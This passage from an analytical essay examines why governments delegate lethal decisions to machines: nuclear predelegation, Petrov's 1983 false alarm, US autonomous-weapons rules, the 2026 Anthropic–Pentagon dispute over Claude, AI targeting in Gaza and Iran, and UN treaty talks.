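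A global pause of the kind Anthropic proposed would need governments to take part and verify one another's compliance. No court can reliably collect damages or fines from a powerful state, so governments would have to rely on inspections and on the threat that the others will end the pause if one cheats.

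## Military pressure to delegate to machines

A few minutes' delay can do far more harm in war than in business, so governments have strong reasons to let agents act without asking first. In the 1950s, they had to decide whether to give that authority to officers in charge of nuclear weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

A government with nuclear weapons wants them always to work when it orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that serve one aim often harm the other. Requiring a code from the president stops a rogue officer from firing the weapons, but it also stops a loyal officer from firing them after an attack has killed the president. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a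 third aim of much stricter civilian control than other weapons require.

Under assertive command, forces can't fire without an order from the top, so they can't retaliate if the enemy destroys the capital. Delegative command avoids this problem by letting the officers who hold the weapons use them if they lose contact with their leaders.

President Eisenhower partly delegated the decision to use nuclear weapons. Instructions based on his May 1957 authorization let the armed forces use them in specified circumstances if there was no time for a presidential decision. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defence secretary to brief the commanders so that they all understood "the letter and the spirit" of the text. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's.

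This arrangement, known as predelegation, prevents an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leaders or cutting its communications. The president's advance orders make the commanders' actions legal, and the president can take back control once contact returns. Predelegation also costs almost nothing, whereas Feaver and Geers think communications that could survive every attack would be prohibitively expensive.

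But advance orders have gaps, as contracts do. By 1968, one plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond against only one of them. Commanders also had their own views about when to attack. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the US bomber force, told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. A commander with advance authority to launch must be able to issue an order that everyone below will obey, so nobody below can tell whether the order is legitimate.

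Feaver and Geers consider predelegation easier to justify for defensive weapons, such as the nuclear-tipped missiles that once protected North America from bombers. There was very little time to fire these missiles, and an unauthorized shot would have been less likely to start a wider war. Governments can also take back authority they have delegated. The United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of its predelegation.

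Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that sorting states into assertive and delegative ones is misleading, because every nuclear state eventually gives its forces the ability to fire, and states differ in when. The crew of a British missile submarine have everything they need to launch even in peacetime. Pakistan probably keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, but would hand battlefield weapons to field units early in a crisis with India because it fears losing contact with those units later. China seems prepared to wait until after a nuclear attack. Narang infers much of this from each state's strategy, since governments keep their command systems secret.

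If he is right, a state's peacetime rules are weak evidence of how it will behave in a crisis. Pakistan's field units, for example, would receive usable weapons when they were under the most stress and had little experience handling them.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

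Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have rejected a false warning themselves, so nobody knows whether he prevented a war. But he did doubt the warning, despite the system's high reported confidence, because he knew how an American attack would probably look. A program built to act on the satellites' report alone would have launched. Another officer might have trusted the warning, though, and one good decision is weak evidence of how often people catch false alarms.

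### How fear changes the sum

Suppose a state is deciding whether to connect its missiles to its warning system for a month, so that they launch automatically. If an attack comes, the automatic response spares the state 100 units of harm. The system has a 0.01% chance of launching by mistake, which would cause 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm from a mistaken launch is therefore 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 unit.

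In a quiet month, the chance of attack is 0.1%, so the automatic response saves an average of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. That is less than the expected cost of 1, so the state should leave the system off. In a crisis, its leaders are more afraid and put the chance of attack at 2%. The expected saving rises to 2, twice the expected cost, and switching the system on looks sensible even though its reliability has not changed.

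The system is worth using only if the chance of attack exceeds 1%, and leaders can easily misjudge such a small probability. If they believe it is 2% when it is really 0.5%, they accept an expected loss of 1 to prevent an expected loss of 0.5. The chance of a mistaken launch may also rise in a crisis, when both sides are moving troops and jamming each other's signals. If that chance exceeds 0.02%, the system is not worth using even if the chance of attack really is 2%.

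A rival that learns about the system has more reason to fear an attack. If its estimate of the chance of attack rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, and it faces the same costs and benefits, it will switch on an automatic system too. Either machine can then start a war by mistake. Much of the harm would fall on other countries. If each government counts only 4,000 of the 10,000 units of harm, it will automate at any chance of attack above 0.4%. This is the same kind of overdelegation as in the game between the two bookkeeping firms.

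### The argument from speed

Some Chinese military writers expect a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has discussed the idea at length and makes a similar argument in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He expects machines to process information faster than people and swarms of drones to overwhelm human defenders, who will respond by automating more. As machines do more of the work, he argues, people will no longer be able to supervise it all and will have to trust the machines.

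Machines can react faster than people in many tasks, such as tracking dozens of incoming missiles, but it is less clear that faster decisions win wars. A warship may have seconds to stop a missile, but an air force planning to bomb a building it has watched for months can usually wait another hour. Scharre himself expects AI to change warfare over decades. He blames slow adoption in the US on bureaucracy, procurement and military culture, and calls it a fallacy to blame ethical rules. If he is right, the Pentagon could gain more speed from faster procurement than from removing human approval.

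The argument also assumes that rivals will automate, but the pressure can build even if they don't, as long as a government believes they will. In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which accuses competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" and gives this as one reason for the United States to adopt AI faster. A government can count another country's drones, but it can't easily see whether their software requires a person's approval, so it may assume that it doesn't.

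Even if combat becomes too fast for people to approve each shot, they can still exercise control beforehand. Deveraux (2026) argues that designing a weapon and assigning its task may be forms of human control. An officer who sends a drone to attack warships for one hour in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships has already made most of the important decisions. This works as long as the drone can recognise a warship and no civilian ships arrive. If a ferry enters the area after 20 minutes, the officer's decision rests on facts that are no longer true, and somebody needs to be able to call the drone back.

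### Why armed forces hold back

Commanders have their own reasons to keep control. An officer who can't predict what a weapon will do can't safely send troops near it. Many officers want more freedom to act, but for themselves and their subordinates. Feaver and Geers quote a retired American general who advised leaders to delegate to "the people who are closest to the problem", which doesn't support delegating to software.

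An unreliable weapon can also be useless if its own side stops trusting it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Scharre, people were in the loop both times, but the automation left them without a proper understanding of what the system was doing. After the second incident, the US military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion, so its speed was of no further benefit.

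This incentive for caution is weaker for rare failures. The manufacturer pays invoices every day and can learn from its mistakes, but an army may go years without fighting a capable enemy. That enemy will also try to cause failures that never occurred in testing. Scharre's examples include corrupted training data and false information planted where an AI system will find it. An army may therefore trust a weapon for years before discovering that it doesn't work.

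Keeping a person in the loop isn't always safer, either. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, has published an argument that human review can fail worst in a crisis, when reviewers have the least time and the most to fear from refusing a strike. Automation bias was common even among testers who risked nothing by saying no. Human review is therefore probably least effective when a government needs it to prevent a mistaken war.

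### What the US rules require

The United States regulates its autonomous weapons mainly through Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term.

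The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request an operator's input. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department must test it under realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces receive them.

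Several kinds of weapon need no such approval, and the directive excludes some systems altogether. The table gives four examples.

| System | What a person decides | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a chosen target | Which target to attack | No senior review |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles | When to switch it on and whether to stop it | No senior review |
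| Drone that finds and attacks its own targets | Where, when and against what kind of target to send it | Senior review before development and again before use |
| Software that recommends targets | Whether to approve each strike | Excluded, unless it is part of a weapon system |

The exemption for missile defence follows the same logic as Feaver and Geers's case for delegating the use of defensive nuclear weapons. There is little time to ask for permission, and a mistake is less likely to start a war. The exemption covers only defences that attack objects, so a system that fired on people approaching a base would need senior approval.

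Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. Any update would replace the 2023 rules described here. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

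Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might provoke such an accident to turn a host country against American bases. His warning shows that rapid adoption can be a military weakness, even for a government that cares only about winning.

The armed forces are reorganising around these weapons. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth had announced the command on 30 September to bring together and improve military drone operations. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

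### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who should decide how the armed forces use the company's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose whom to kill on their own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence, but considered current models too unreliable for them. In late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

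Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so "any lawful purpose" could include the weapons Anthropic had ruled out. People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Two sides could sign a contract banning such weapons and still disagree about whether it covered a particular drone.

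Both sides had a reasonable concern about control. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could withdraw a tool that soldiers depended on, which is the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma. Anthropic was concerned with the "never" side. A supplier's refusal adds a check that doesn't depend on the armed forces' own judgment, but voters can't remove a supplier's managers who use that power badly.

Trump's memorandum later addressed the Pentagon's concern. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

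Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, explain why governments keep revising such arrangements. A state that depends on private experts gains more from their skill if it lets them work freely than if it supervises them closely. Rapid technical change favours leaving firms alone, while rivalry between states favours control. When both pressures are strong, Johansen and Kruck expect strict rules backed by sanctions. The contract terms in Trump's memorandum fit this prediction, and its demand for several competing suppliers would reduce the state's dependence on any one.

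Their theory concerns a state's control over companies, not machines, but it suggests that rivalry affects control in more than one way. The same memorandum tightened the government's control over its suppliers while pressing government agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Targeting software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces use AI most heavily to find and recommend targets. A person still approves the strike, so these systems are not autonomous weapons under the usual definition. The value of this approval depends on what the person checks and how much time they have.

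The best-known report on review times concerns the war in Gaza. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One of his six anonymous sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that the target was a man. The sources also said that the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

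If the officers' account is correct, a lack of staff doesn't explain the short reviews. Spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 people takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each, which would have left time to consult other evidence, would take 20 analysts about a year, a small commitment for a large military. The military had some choice about how carefully to check, though it may have felt it could not wait.

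In Ukraine, jamming has been a stronger reason for automation than lack of time. Operators choose a target through a drone's camera but often lose contact as the drone approaches. Software can then steer it for the last stretch. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. The operator has already chosen the target, so the software takes over less of the decision than Lavender reportedly did, even though it controls the weapon and Lavender did not. However, the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears in the final seconds.

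The largest reported use was in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help find and select targets, helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the strike rate doesn't show how long or how carefully people reviewed each target. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

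### The school in Minab

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The cause is less certain, though Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November 2026.

Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

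These statements are compatible. The software could have worked as designed and still recommended the school because somebody had given it old information. A human could have made the final decision after seeing only that information. The use of AI in the campaign also does not show that AI caused this strike, since armed forces bombed the wrong buildings because of outdated records long before they used AI.

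If the officials are right that the intelligence was outdated, saving the school would have required a recent photograph or someone who knew the area, rather than more time to review the same file. The reported warnings suggest that some people had better information. If so, part of the failure was that nobody with the power to stop the strike acted on it. Amodei's statement also shows a problem with oversight by suppliers, because a company can't enforce limits on how customers use its model if it doesn't know how they use it.

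CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the law should treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. Rules that now apply mainly to the weapons that hit targets would then also cover the software that does most to choose them. The law would need to define targeting software clearly, because armed forces use software for almost everything. A sensible test might be whether the software proposes particular people or places to attack, which would include Maven but exclude weather forecasting software.

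### Minimum decision times

One proposed remedy is to require a minimum time between a system's recommendation and the decision to strike. Critics object that a rival may ignore the rule and gain an advantage. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much the rule weakens the side that follows it.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 100 are aimed at the wrong target. Reviewers catch 10 of the mistakes if they spend 20 seconds on each strike, and 60 if they spend ten minutes. If 30 genuine targets escape during the longer wait, the army loses 30 useful strikes but avoids 50 more mistaken ones and saves the bombs it would have used on them. An army could therefore require ten-minute reviews for its own benefit, whatever its enemy does.

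The rule would have far greater drawbacks if most targets could escape within minutes, and it makes no sense when the task is to stop an incoming missile. It would also achieve little if reviewers spent the extra time waiting instead of checking. A useful rule would therefore exempt urgent defence and require evidence from a source the software had not used.

A nuclear-armed state can gain time by making sure that enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack. In the earlier calculation, an automatic response saved 100 units because a slower one might have come too late. If the state has missiles hidden at sea that can wait, automation might save only 20. Automation would then be worthwhile only if the chance of attack were above 5%, so a crisis with a 2% chance would no longer justify it. This fits Narang's description of China, which can delegate late because it is confident that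 it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and hardened communications are expensive, and few states can match American ones, but a state can build them without a rival's agreement.

### Putting human judgment into law

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A defence secretary can revise a directive but needs Congress to amend a statute. The bill would require commanders and operators to retain "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving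 autonomous weapons to Congress.

NOTUS points out that the bill does not define human judgment. A reviewer who approves a strike after 20 seconds might satisfy the bill. Separate draft legislation in the U.S. Senate (2026) would make the Pentagon sort its autonomous weapons and supporting AI by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risks to its personnel and to civilians. It would also require that operators be able to switch off systems that behave illegally or in unintended ways. Sorting systems by risk would let Congress require more human judgment for a strike on a city than for the defence of a ship. The requirement to report incidents may be just as useful, because it would give Congress evidence for tightening or relaxing the rules.

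The ban on AI launch decisions is the easiest part to define, because it concerns one kind of decision and allows no exceptions. It would still let AI influence the warnings and advice that reach a president. The satellites Petrov monitored could not launch anything, but their false alarm was dangerous because people might have believed it.

### The UN talks and rivals who may not comply

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia kept members from opening negotiations on a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short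 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed, because those laws were not written for automated targeting. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

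The 98 states could write a treaty of their own, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could be similarly fragile, and compliance would be harder to check. Inspectors can find a stockpile of mines, but an army could remove the human approval step from its drones with a software update.

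The objection is therefore strong for weapons whose main advantage is speed. A state that expects drone swarms will not promise to have a person approve each defensive shot, and US policy does not require this. The objection is weaker for rules on targeting software, since careful checks can save munitions and avoid killing the wrong people even if the enemy does not check. States could also agree on measures that others can observe, such as keeping autonomous weapons out of certain areas or notifying one another when one malfunctions.

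The pressure to delegate is weakest for nuclear launches. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping this commitment. But if China secretly automated its launches, automating American launches in response would not make the United States safer, because the Chinese system could still launch by mistake and the American one could too.
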